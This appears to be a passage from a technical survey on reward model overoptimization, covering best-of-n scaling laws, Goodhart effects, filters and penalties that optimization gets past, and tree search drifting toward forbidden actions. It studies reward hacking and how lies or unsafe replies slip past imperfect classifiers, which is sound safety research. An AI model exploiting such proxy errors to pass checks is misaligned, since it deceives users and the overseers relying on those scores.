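Gao and colleagues made the foundational measurement of overoptimization, using the artificial true score described earlier. The reward model that supplied this score labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers kept 10% of the pairs for validation and trained the smaller proxies on the rest. The prompts were a broad range of written instructions, and in most experiments the policy had 1.2 billion parameters.

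They plotted the true score against d, the square root of the KL divergence, and set the initial policy's average score to zero. For best-of-n, the curve fitted

R(d) = d(α − βd).

The coefficient α is the initial rate of improvement, and β controls how fast the improvement fades and reverses. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the search up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the curve predicted the new results well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to the original data, because they could not adjust the form after seeing the new results.

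The slope α − 2βd is zero at d = α/2β, where the curve peaks at a height of α²/4β. One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but it is the position of the maximum. With the illustrative values α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.25, which corresponds to about 5.1 nats, or n ≈ 430.

| Candidates (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.79 |
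| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 0.99 |
| 430 | 5.1 | 2.25 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.01 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.85 |

With these values, ten draws give more than three quarters of the maximum gain. Past the peak, the gain falls slowly at first, dropping by about a sixth between 430 and 60,000 draws. It returns to zero at d = 4.5, which would take about 1.7 billion draws.

Larger proxies gave better results. Both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for a given size. More training data also raised the true score and reduced overoptimization, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely did better than chance.

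The experiment covered only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher true score and gained less from the search. Unexpectedly, it did not exploit the proxy's errors faster. Its true score peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and true score was also nearly the same.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the scores for a single prompt change much less regularly. Gao and colleagues show the replies selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 1, the reply was a confused passage about mussels. At n = 10, the search selected the right answer, "A sponge". At n = 100, it selected a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge answer but a negative true score. At n = 30,000, it selected a sentence about potholes,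 which had the highest proxy score of the four and a true score slightly above the sponge answer's.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with openly available models and flipped a quarter of the training labels to simulate disagreement between human judges, who typically agree on only 60–75% of comparisons. It again found overoptimization when searching with a single reward model, with n up to 12,500. The effect also occurs outside text. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, and found that larger batches increasingly favoured candidates whose predicted safety and task scores were too optimistic.

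These curves measure average quality better than they measure compliance with a moral rule. If each lie lowers the true score by one point and the search raises the rate of lying from 0.1% to 10%, the average falls by only about 0.1 points, which a larger gain elsewhere can hide. A developer has to count violations separately to detect the increase.

### Best-of-n compared with reinforcement learning

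Gao and colleagues also optimized the same proxies by reinforcement learning, and the true score fitted a different form:

R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

The curve peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so the formula probably fails very close to the initial policy, but the alternatives tested fitted worse.

As divergence increased, reinforcement learning improved and overoptimized more slowly than best-of-n. Its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while that of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning can also reach much larger divergences. Most of Coste and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs stayed below 150 nats, but best-of-n would need more than 10⁶⁵ draws to reach that divergence under the standard formula. They calculated divergence differently for the two methods, so the comparison is rough.

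Much of the difference between reinforcement learning and best-of-n disappears when one plots the true score against the proxy score instead. Reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy score to match the early gains of best-of-n, but it reached a higher peak before declining. So Gao and colleagues did not find that search is inherently worse for the true score. Training against the same flawed proxy also made the true score rise and then fall.

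In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", penalizing KL divergence during training raised the proxy score at each divergence but did not measurably raise the true score. The penalty did no more to prevent the fall in true score than stopping the training early. The paper warns that this result may depend on its training settings.

Fresh labels should help more. Suppose the developer divides a training run into k equal stages and trains a new reward model on new labels before each one. If α and β stay the same and the stages' distances add up to d, the fitted curve implies that the final true score rises by βd ln k. Gao and colleagues derived this from the formula but did not test it, and they expect it to break down when the stages become very short.

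### Why the true score stops rising

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues use Manheim and Garrabrant's classification to separate several ways this can happen.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy equals the true score plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The best of 1,000 draws then has a proxy score about 4.6 above average, but on average only half of that is real. In general, the real share of the excess is

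Var(true score) / (Var(true score) + Var(error)).

The search finds a reply whose true score is about 2.3 above average, compared with about 3.2 if the search had used a perfect score. Under these assumptions, noise reduces the gain from search, but more search never makes the result worse. Regressional Goodhart can therefore explain why the true score rises more slowly than the proxy, but not why it falls.

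Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search reaches replies unlike those the reward model was trained on. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and a strong search will then return answers that are far too long. They expect extremal Goodhart to account for most of the decline in true score, and so for most of the coefficient β. Their finding that β shrinks with larger proxies fits that explanation, but they did not test it directly.

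The decline can begin without any unfamiliar answers if the proxy's errors vary more for bad answers than for good ones. Suppose 90% of a policy's answers are right, with proxy scores that average 1 and have a standard deviation of 1. The other 10% are wrong, and their scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Right answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one among those scoring above 2, but above 5, wrong answers outnumber right ones about 22 to one. Moderate search therefore improves the results, but strong search makes them worse. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maxima, to characterize when best-of-n keeps improving and when it overoptimizes.

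Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy rewards a feature that accompanies quality without causing it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but choosing long answers doesn't make them informative. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the policy manipulates the proxy. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and they warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

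For a rule against lying, noise means the reward model sometimes misses a familiar kind of lie. Better labels and larger reward models reduce that problem. The extremal case is a kind of lie that appeared in none of the comparisons.

### How the peak depends on the amount of data

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the coefficients depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. If K is the KL divergence the developer allows and M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, the largest achievable gain in true score is roughly proportional to

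√min(ln M, K).

The derivation treats the true scores of different replies as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and combines two limits. One applies even with a perfect score. Raising the distribution's mean by δ takes δ²/(2σ²) nats of KL divergence, so K nats can raise it by at most σ√(2K). This limit explains the square root in the earlier curves.

The other limit comes from the number of comparisons, M. They involve at most 2M replies and give no information about any others, so the developer can expect only average quality from the rest. The best of 2M draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is at most about σ√(2 ln 2M) above the mean. Aouad and colleagues also account for the fraction p of replies that suit a given prompt, which replaces 2M with about 2pM.

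If K is much smaller than ln(pM), the developer could still gain from more optimization, but if K is much larger, the extra optimization brings no benefit and risks overoptimization. Since best-of-n uses about ln n − 1 nats, the useful number of candidates should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter judge described earlier and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest average true score over all n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve in √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a curve in M.

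The evidence that gains grow very slowly with data is therefore strong, but the evidence for the exact form is weaker. A curve in ln M explained 99.0% of the variation in the same test, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √ln M did. But statistical tests favoured √ln M for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. The two forms are hard to distinguish because √ln M increases by a factor of only 1.4 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

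The experiment also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so it can't show whether the gain came from more comparisons or from more varied prompts. The true scores were not exactly normal, and in the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined they were skewed towards low values. The law still fitted, which suggests that it doesn't depend closely on the scores being normal.

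They repeated the test, replacing best-of-n with the ideal solution to KL-penalized reinforcement learning. They approximated this solution by reweighting the 8,192 sampled replies to each prompt, without training a policy. The peaks followed the same pattern, so the amount of data limits both methods in much the same way, at least in this idealized comparison.

The assumption that comparisons give no information about other replies matters most for a moral rule. Real reward models generalize, and a developer who trains one to detect lies relies on it to recognize lies that nobody labelled. The derivation accounts for generalization only through p, which Aouad and colleagues call a stylized measure of how well the data carry over between prompts. If lies are rare among the labelled replies, the total M also greatly overstates how much the proxy has learned about lying.

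### When the curve has a single peak

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) claim that if a developer finds a peak in the true score at some n, more search can't make the score rise again. Their theorem is that, for any bounded and non-negative true score, the expected true score under best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or has exactly one turning point.

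This leaves four possible curves. The true score can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Khalaf and colleagues call a rise followed by a fall "reward hacking", and a fall followed by a rise "reward grokking".

Their illustration uses the position u, from 0 to 1, as the proxy score. The true score is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled so that its maximum, at u = 12/13, is 1. It falls to zero at u = 1. The expected true score is 0.19 with one draw, peaks at 0.68 with 12 or 13 draws, and falls to 0.27 with 100 and 0.03 with 1,000.

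The theorem is false as stated. Take a true score of 1 for positions from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.999 to 1, and 0 everywhere else. It is bounded and non-negative, and best-of-n returns a reply worth 1 with probability

0.6ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Candidates (n) | Expected true score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.112 |
| 12 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 |

As n grows, the expected score rises, falls and rises again, so it has two turning points. The search first moves towards the good replies just above the middle, then passes them, and at much larger n starts to find the good replies at the very top. The proof by Khalaf and colleagues misapplies a theorem by the mathematician Samuel Karlin. The theorem limits how often an average can change sign when the function being averaged stays fixed, but the function in their proof changes with n.

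The conclusion does hold if the true score also changes direction at most once as one moves up the proxy ranking. This follows from how one more draw changes the expected true score. The draw moves the winner past position u if the first n draws all lie below u and the new one lies above it, which has probability uⁿ(1 − u). The expected change is therefore the slope of the true score at each position, multiplied by this probability and added up over all positions.

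Suppose the true score rises up to position m and falls after it. Dividing the sum by mⁿ doesn't change its sign, and turns uⁿ into (u/m)ⁿ. As n grows, this factor shrinks for positions below m, which contribute gains, and grows for positions above m, which contribute losses. Once another draw lowers the expected true score, every later draw does too, so the expected true score can have only one peak. The same argument with the signs reversed covers a true score that falls and then rises. More generally, Karlin's theorem implies that the expected true score can change direction no more often than the true score does along the ranking.

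The three-reply example meets the condition. With a penalty of 4, the developer's true scores, in ranking order, are 1, 3 and −2, and the average has one peak. With a penalty of 6, the ranking goes from honest to lying and back to honest, so the share of honest replies falls and then recovers, which Khalaf and colleagues call "reward grokking".

Real reward models may not meet this condition, which also has to hold for the true score averaged over prompts at each position. Even if each prompt's true score has a single peak, the peaks may be at different positions, and the average can then have several. HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing n, looks for a point where the expected true score stops changing, so if there are several such points it may choose a poor one.

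Their experiments show both the usual pattern and exceptions. In an artificial test, they generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and gave each a proxy score equal to its true score, except at the top of the range, where they reversed the order. The true score eventually fell as n grew. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, ordinary best-of-n did noticeably worse than a milder selection rule from about n = 50. At that n, 92% of batches contain at least one summary from the top 5%.

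Khalaf and colleagues also trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, and used them to choose among 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the true score rose and then fell as n increased, more markedly when the labels were noisy or the data scarce. In others, it fell from the start. In a few, it fell or stayed flat at low and moderate n and then rose suddenly, and they left the cause to future work.

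## Filtering or pricing violations under best-of-n

In the three-reply example, the developer can always tell whether a reply is a lie. In practice, a classifier has to judge, and it makes mistakes. Two research groups have measured what happens under best-of-n when language models are paired with imperfect classifiers, one using a filter and the other a penalty.

Both groups used models that rate how harmful a reply is, so harmfulness stands in for the moral rule in every measurement below. Neither group tested a rule against lying. The mathematics carries over to any rule that a reply either keeps or breaks, but the percentages don't. A classifier can often detect instructions for making a weapon from the text alone, while detecting a lie requires information about the facts and what the model had reason to believe.

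### How ranking amplifies a filter's mistakes

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a common design in which the system draws n candidates, a learned filter rejects those it rates as unsafe, and a reward model ranks the rest.

The design can fail in two stages. The filter first accepts some unsafe replies by mistake, which Wachi and colleagues call contamination. The ranking may then choose those replies more often than their share of the accepted set would predict, which they call amplification. They use the term "safety hacking" for the outcome in which the returned reply passes the filter but breaks the actual rule.

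How much amplification occurs depends on how highly the reward model scores the filter's mistakes. For any score t, let a be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let u be the probability that a single draw is unsafe, passes the filter and scores above t. If the batch contains at least one such unsafe reply and no such safe reply, the search must return an unsafe one. The system therefore breaks the rule with probability at least

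(1 − a)ⁿ − (1 − a − u)ⁿ.

The same reasoning with the roles reversed gives an upper limit. If the batch contains a safe reply above t and no unsafe one above t, the search must return a safe reply, so the system breaks the rule with probability at most

1 − (1 − u)ⁿ + (1 − a − u)ⁿ.

Both bounds hold for every t, so each can be evaluated at the t that makes it tightest. Suppose 1% of draws are unsafe replies that pass the filter and outscore every safe reply. If t is the highest safe score, a is zero and the lower bound is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, so with 500 candidates the system breaks the rule at least 99% of the time.

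Wachi and colleagues also prove that the violation rate approaches 100% if, as n grows, t can be raised so that na, the expected number of safe replies above t, shrinks to zero while nu, the expected number of unsafe ones, grows without limit. This requires the scores of the unsafe replies that pass the filter to have a heavier upper tail than those of the safe replies. The condition holds, for example, if the true scores are bounded and the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a larger spread for unsafe replies. The rate then approaches 100% however rare unsafe replies are, although it takes a larger n when they are rarer.

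A low average error does not guarantee safety here either. Wachi and colleagues construct cases in which the filter and the reward model both have average errors as small as one likes, but the search still almost always returns an unsafe reply once n is large enough.

These results apply to one prompt at a time. If the tail condition holds for 10% of prompts, the violation rate over all prompts eventually reaches at least 10%, but it does not have to approach 100%.

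### A filter that misses one lie in ten

With an exact filter, the three-reply system never lies. Suppose instead that the filter catches nine lies in ten. The policy lies once in 1,000 draws, so one draw in 10,000 is a lie that passes the filter. Such a lie has a task score of 8, which beats every honest reply, so the system lies whenever a batch of n draws contains one. The probability of this is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

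| Candidates (n) | Lies with no filter | Lies with the leaky filter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 63% |

With the filter, the same failure occurs at an n ten times as large. If the filter missed one lie in a hundred, the failure would occur at an n a hundred times as large. To keep lies below 1% of replies at n = 1,000, the filter can miss no more than about one lie in a hundred, and its miss rate must fall tenfold for each tenfold increase in n.

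The example gives every lie the same score, but the scores of real lies vary. The lies that get past a filter may be the fluent, plausible ones that a reward model also scores highly. If so, the filter would delay the failure by less than its miss rate suggests.

### The filter experiments

Wachi and colleagues first ran a simulation in which 39% of draws were safe and accepted, 1% were unsafe and accepted, and the filter correctly rejected the other 60%. Safe replies had a true score of 0.8, and accepted unsafe ones had a true score of 0.2. The proxy score was the true score plus a normally distributed error, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe replies and 1.0 for accepted unsafe ones.

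The violation rate rose from 0.023 at n = 1 to 0.9996 at n = 8,192, and the average true score fell from about 0.79 to 0.20. When both kinds of reply had the same error of 0.2, the violation rate fell to zero by n = 32. Choosing at random among the accepted replies kept the rate near its starting value at every n. The failure therefore requires a filter that misses some violations, a large n, and a reward model that sometimes greatly overrates the violations the filter misses.

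The language-model experiment used 714 requests for harmful content from three public test sets, with 256 replies to each sampled from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, filtered the replies, and a reward model called Beaver ranked the accepted ones. A separate classifier from the HarmBench test suite identified which accepted replies were actually unsafe.

With Beaver as the reward model, the share of returned replies that were unsafe rose from 9.1% at n = 1 to 13.4% at n = 256. When Wachi and colleagues replaced Beaver with Skywork, the share fell to 6.8%. Both runs used the same candidates, filter decisions and safety labels, so the difference came entirely from the ranking.

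The violations fell into two cases. In the unsafe-only case, the filter accepted only unsafe replies, so any ranking would have returned one. In the competitive case, the filter accepted both safe and unsafe replies, and an unsafe one scored highest.

| | Unsafe-only | Competitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate, either reward model | 9.1% | 0% | 9.1% |
| 256 candidates, Beaver | 1.6% | 11.7% | 13.4% |
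| 256 candidates, Skywork | 1.6% | 5.3% | 6.8% |

(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.) Drawing more candidates helped in that the accepted set then almost always included a safe reply. The ranking more than cancelled this benefit with Beaver, but with Skywork the safe replies had the longer upper tail, and the benefit outweighed the harm.

A different filter, ShieldGemma, showed the same pattern with a smaller rise, from 12.1% to 14.8%. When both safe and unsafe replies passed this filter at n = 256, best-of-n chose an unsafe one 35% of the time.

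The language-model results support the mechanism, but the effect was much weaker than in the simulation. Going from one candidate to 256 raised the violation rate by about half. Skywork's better result covers only the values of n tested, and a few unsafe replies with extreme scores could still dominate the selections at a larger n.

The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes. The experiment counts returned replies on which two classifiers disagree, so some of the rise with Beaver could come from harmless replies that the HarmBench classifier wrongly labels unsafe. People would have to read the selected replies to find out. The requests were deliberately harmful, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use.

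### Limiting how strongly the ranking selects

Wachi and colleagues also tested a milder rule, constrained pessimistic sampling, which belongs to a wider family of methods that limit how far selection can go. It chooses among the accepted replies at random, favouring those with higher scores. The procedure is:

1. Clip the proxy scores to a fixed range of width S.
2. Find a cutoff score, which depends on the candidates and on a setting β.
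3. Give each reply above the cutoff a probability proportional to its distance above it, and give the others zero.

A larger β lowers the cutoff and brings the choice closer to an even lottery. For any n, an accepted reply's probability is at most 1 + S/β times what it would be in an even lottery. The violation rate is therefore at most 1 + S/β times the unsafe share of the accepted set.

In the simulation, the unsafe share was 2.5%, S was 4 and β was 1, so the rate could be at most 12.5%. The more general bound that Wachi and colleagues prove gives 34% for these values. The measured rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every n. With β reduced to 0.02, which brings the rule close to plain best-of-n, the rate reached 15% at n = 8,192.

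The milder rule did worse than plain selection when Skywork supplied the scores. At n = 256, its violation rate was 8.7%, compared with 6.8% for returning the top-scoring reply. The milder rule limits how far the returned replies can differ from the accepted set, for better or worse. Skywork's highest-scoring replies were disproportionately safe, so stronger selection made the returned replies safer, and the milder rule limited that improvement.

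The three-reply example behaves the same way. With a penalty of 4, limiting the search prevents lies, but with a penalty of 6, expanding it from 100 candidates to 1,000 almost eliminates them. A developer who doesn't know which kind of score they have may still prefer the milder rule, because it prevents the worst outcome.

### Calibrating a price

A developer who uses a penalty has to choose its size. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called LARA that calculates the size from a limit on average harm. LARA adapts Safe RLHF, a training method that uses separate models for helpfulness and harm. The reward model gives each reply a reward r for helpfulness, and the cost model gives it a cost c for harm.

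*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes how Safe RLHF trains its cost model. The training data record which of two replies is safer and label each reply safe or unsafe, so a cost above zero is meant to indicate an unsafe reply. Safe RLHF then adjusts the policy's weights to raise the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.

LARA leaves the weights alone and ranks replies by

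r − λc,

where λ is the price of one unit of cost. To find λ, Chittepu and colleagues start from the problem that Safe RLHF solves. Among all policies with an average cost of at most τ, they look for the one with the highest average reward after subtracting β times the KL divergence from the reference policy.

They solve it through the dual problem. Suppose a policy no longer has to obey the limit, but its result is lowered by λ for each unit by which its average cost exceeds τ, and raised by λ for each unit by which it stays below. Let g(λ) be the best adjusted result any policy can achieve. This adjustment never lowers the result of a policy within the limit, so g(λ) is at least as high as the best unadjusted result within the limit. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes g(λ). If some policy has an average cost strictly below τ, the minimum equals the best unadjusted result within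 the limit.

This reduces a search over all policies to a search for one number, λ. For a given λ, the best policy is the exact solution to KL-penalized reinforcement learning with r − λc as the reward. The slope of g at λ is τ minus this policy's average cost. Raising λ never raises that cost, so the developer can use binary search, which tries the middle of a range of values of λ and discards the half that can't contain the answer. If the average cost is within the limit at λ = 0, no penalty is needed.

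Chittepu and colleagues calibrated λ on 2,000 prompts with 20 sampled replies each. They reweighted the replies to estimate the average cost at each value of λ. To allow for sampling error, they repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting λ values. This took about two minutes.

For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, best-of-20 without a penalty had an average cost of −3.5. A limit of −4 gave a penalty weight of about 0.6 and an average cost of −4.13. Tightening the limit to −4.5 raised the weight to 17.4, and no weight could bring the average cost down to −5. For a Qwen model of the same size, the limit was 0.8 because its replies had higher costs to begin with. The limits were therefore based on what each model could achieve, not on a judgment about how much harm is acceptable.

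### What an average budget permits

Suppose that in the three-reply example a lie gets a violation score of 1 and an honest reply gets 0. The average score is then the lying rate, and a limit of 2% permits one lie in every fifty replies. Because the average runs over all prompts, the system could lie every time someone asks about a particular product, as long as those questions make up no more than 2% of prompts.

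Averaging graded costs can hide rare, severe violations. If one reply in 10,000 contains a lie with a cost of 100, it adds only 0.01 to the average. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of limits on average cost and proposes comparing the whole distribution of costs with the reference policy's. In its strict form, the condition requires that costs above any given level be no more frequent than under the reference policy. If costs can only be 0 or 1, the lying rate may not rise above the reference policy's 0.1%.

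Other researchers have tried to strengthen the guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets even its average limit, and adds a probabilistic guarantee. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) aims for safe replies with probability approaching one by tracking the safety constraint while the model generates a reply.

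A penalty that keeps the average violation rate within a limit may also stop doing so when n changes. With β = 1, the ideal policy in the three-reply example lies in 2% of its replies when λ ≈ 3.9. A developer might round λ up to 4 and use it in best-of-n.

| Candidates (n) | Lying rate at λ = 4 | Within the 2% budget? | Lowest price that meets the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | Yes | 0 |
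| 100 | 9.5% | No | Just above 7 |
| 1,000 | 63% | No | Just above 5 |

At λ = 4, the budget holds up to n = 20 and fails from n = 21. The penalty needed to stay within the budget rises and then falls as n grows. With 10 candidates, lies are too rare to exceed the budget even without a penalty. With 100, many batches that contain a lie have no excellent reply, so the penalty has to lower the lie's score below that of the ordinary reply. With 1,000, almost every batch contains an excellent reply, so the penalty only has to lower the lie's score below that of the excellent reply.

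Chittepu and colleagues recommend using at least as many candidates as there were replies per prompt in the calibration, because with fewer candidates the penalty for violations would be too harsh. Their advice doesn't guard against the opposite error, since the penalty can be too low with many more candidates.

Calibrating on 20 replies per prompt can also set the penalty too low from the start. If every prompt resembled the example, only about 2% of prompts would have a lie among their 20 replies. Reweighting can't add a lie that isn't in the sample, so the estimated lying rate would be about 2% even with no penalty, and the binary search would tend to settle on a penalty well below 3.9. A developer avoids both problems by calibrating with the same n as the deployed system and measuring the lying rate of the replies that best-of-n returns.

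### The results for LARA and the disagreement between judges

Chittepu and colleagues compared LARA with other methods on 1,024 test prompts, using two kinds of judge. The first was a pair of published reward and cost models from the group behind Safe RLHF. By these models' scores, best-of-20 with the calibrated penalty coefficient best balanced helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. Without a penalty, best-of-20 produced highly harmful replies. Raising the coefficient from 0.6 to 2 made the replies less helpful and only slightly safer.

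The second judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated each reply from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. It ranked the methods in a broadly similar order to the first judge, but its ratings of best-of-20 hardly changed with the penalty for violations, even when the penalty was zero.

Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini's tendency to conflate helpfulness and harmlessness. Its ratings of the two correlated at 0.73 across all methods and penalty weights, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. They recommend relying on the reward and cost models, since a judge that can't separate the two qualities won't detect a trade-off between them.

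The correlations fit that explanation, but they also fit a less favourable one. LARA's cost model and the cost model used as a judge learned from related data, so they may share mistakes. The price could then have changed features of the replies that both models associate with harm, without making the replies much safer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to keywords. In one example, a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, and the cost model rated the reply, which was to call a locksmith or wait, as unsafe. Human ratings of the replies that LARA selected at each price would help decide between the two explanations.

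Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness under both judges, so in this test, training against separate reward and cost models did better than searching with them. But the comparison doesn't equalize the amount of optimization. Best-of-20 can move the outputs only about 2 nats from the reference policy, and reinforcement learning can move them much further.

### Pricing each reply separately

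In training, Pandit and colleagues still limit the average cost. For best-of-n, they instead apply a limit d to each reply's cost and rank candidates by

r − λ max(c − d, 0),

so a reply pays nothing until its cost exceeds d. They show that if at least one candidate has a cost of at most d, a high enough price guarantees that the returned reply's cost is at most d + ε, for any chosen margin ε. They put the necessary price at R/ε, where R is the largest possible reward. This is correct if rewards are never negative. If they range from −R to R, as the paper allows elsewhere, the price has to be twice as high, because a safe candidate may start 2R behind an unsafe one.

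They report that more than 90% of replies are safe with ten candidates, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF. Unlike LARA's penalty, theirs doesn't depend on n, because the guarantee holds for any batch that contains a candidate within the limit.

But the guarantee covers only the learned cost. If the cost model rates a lie below d, the lie receives no penalty at any λ. In the three-reply example, a cost model that overlooks one lie in ten therefore produces the same lying rates as the leaky filter, including 9.5% at n = 1,000, however high the developer sets λ.

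## Tree search, guided decoding and exact search

Best-of-n scores only finished replies. Tree search also has to score unfinished ones, so its results depend on how accurate those early estimates are.

### One round of AlphaZero-style search

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned board games by combining tree search with a neural network. For any position, the network outputs a prior (the policy's probability for each possible action) and a value (an estimate of the final result). Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, describe the search as a series of simulations, each with four steps:

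1. Select: start from the current state and keep taking the action with the highest selection score until reaching a state that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expand: add that state to the tree.
3. Evaluate: get the new state's value and the priors of its actions from the network. If the game has ended, use the actual result.
4. Back up: go back along the path, add one to the visit count of each action on it, and update each action's average value.

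The selection score of an action is

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the action's average value so far, P is its prior, n is the number of times the search has tried it from this state, N is the total for all actions from this state, and c is a constant. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is larger for actions to which the policy assigns a higher prior and shrinks each time the search tries the action. After the last simulation, AlphaZero chooses its move at random, with probability proportional to the visit counts.

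The procedure also works for text, with a sentence or a reasoning step as the action.

### How visits override the prior

Suppose the developer's score fails to penalize a forbidden action enough. The forbidden action has a prior of 0.01 and a value of 0.6, while the permitted one has a prior of 0.99 and a value of 0.5. Let c be 1. After 10 visits to the forbidden action and 90 to the permitted one, the selection scores are

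- forbidden: 0.6 + 0.01 × 10/11 ≈ 0.609
- permitted: 0.5 + 0.99 × 10/91 ≈ 0.609.

The two are nearly equal, so the search will keep dividing its visits in about this proportion for a while. It now takes the forbidden action about one time in ten, compared with one in a hundred for the policy.

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed what these visit shares approximate. Let y be a way of dividing the visits among the actions. The search comes close to the y that maximizes

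average value under y − λ × KL(prior ‖ y), with λ = c√N / (A + N),

where A is the number of actions. The penalty for leaving the prior therefore has a weight λ that shrinks roughly as c/√N. The exact solution gives each action the share

λP / (α − Q),

where α is the number that makes the shares add up to one.

This KL divergence has the opposite direction from the one in KL-penalized reinforcement learning, because it averages over the prior's actions rather than the search's. The last column of the table shows the share that the reinforcement learning solution would give the forbidden action at the same λ.

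| Visits (N) | λ | Forbidden share, tree search | Forbidden share, reinforcement learning solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.264 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 0.098 | 10.9% | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 68.9% | 19.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 90.1% | 99.6% |

The network and the score are the same in every row. Tree search moves away from the prior sooner, but the permitted action still gets about 1% of the visits after a million simulations. Frankston and Howard note that in a similar two-choice game, the share of the worse choice falls only as 1/√N.

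The visit counts follow the exact solution closely only when there are enough simulations. Grill and colleagues replaced the counts with the exact solution in MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero, and tested both versions on the video game Ms. Pacman. The exact version did much better with 5 simulations per move, but the two were close with about 24 or more.

AlphaZero also trains its network to match the visit shares, so each search result becomes the prior for later searches, and the effects of small searches can add up. If the values stay the same and the network learns the shares exactly, three rounds of 100-visit search and training raise the forbidden share from 1% to 11%, then 34%, then 58%.

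### Actions that the search has not tried

The table assumes that both values are already known. In practice, the search has to try an action to estimate its value, and a low prior can delay the first try for a long time. In Frankston and Howard's version, an untried action starts with a value of zero. If the first simulation tries the permitted action, the forbidden one gets its first visit only when its bonus of 0.01√N exceeds the permitted action's total selection score. With the numbers above, that takes about 2,700 visits.

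The forbidden share is then zero at 100 and 1,000 visits, instead of 11% and 69%. Once the forbidden action has been visited for the first time, it has a value of 0.6 and few visits, so the search picks it every time for tens of thousands of simulations, and its share is 73% by 10,000 visits. A developer who tested the system with 2,000 simulations per move would see no violations, while one who deployed it with 10,000 would see them in most moves.

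Grill and colleagues give untried actions an initial value equal to the lowest found anywhere in the tree, and warn that the search may need a large budget to try some actions even once.

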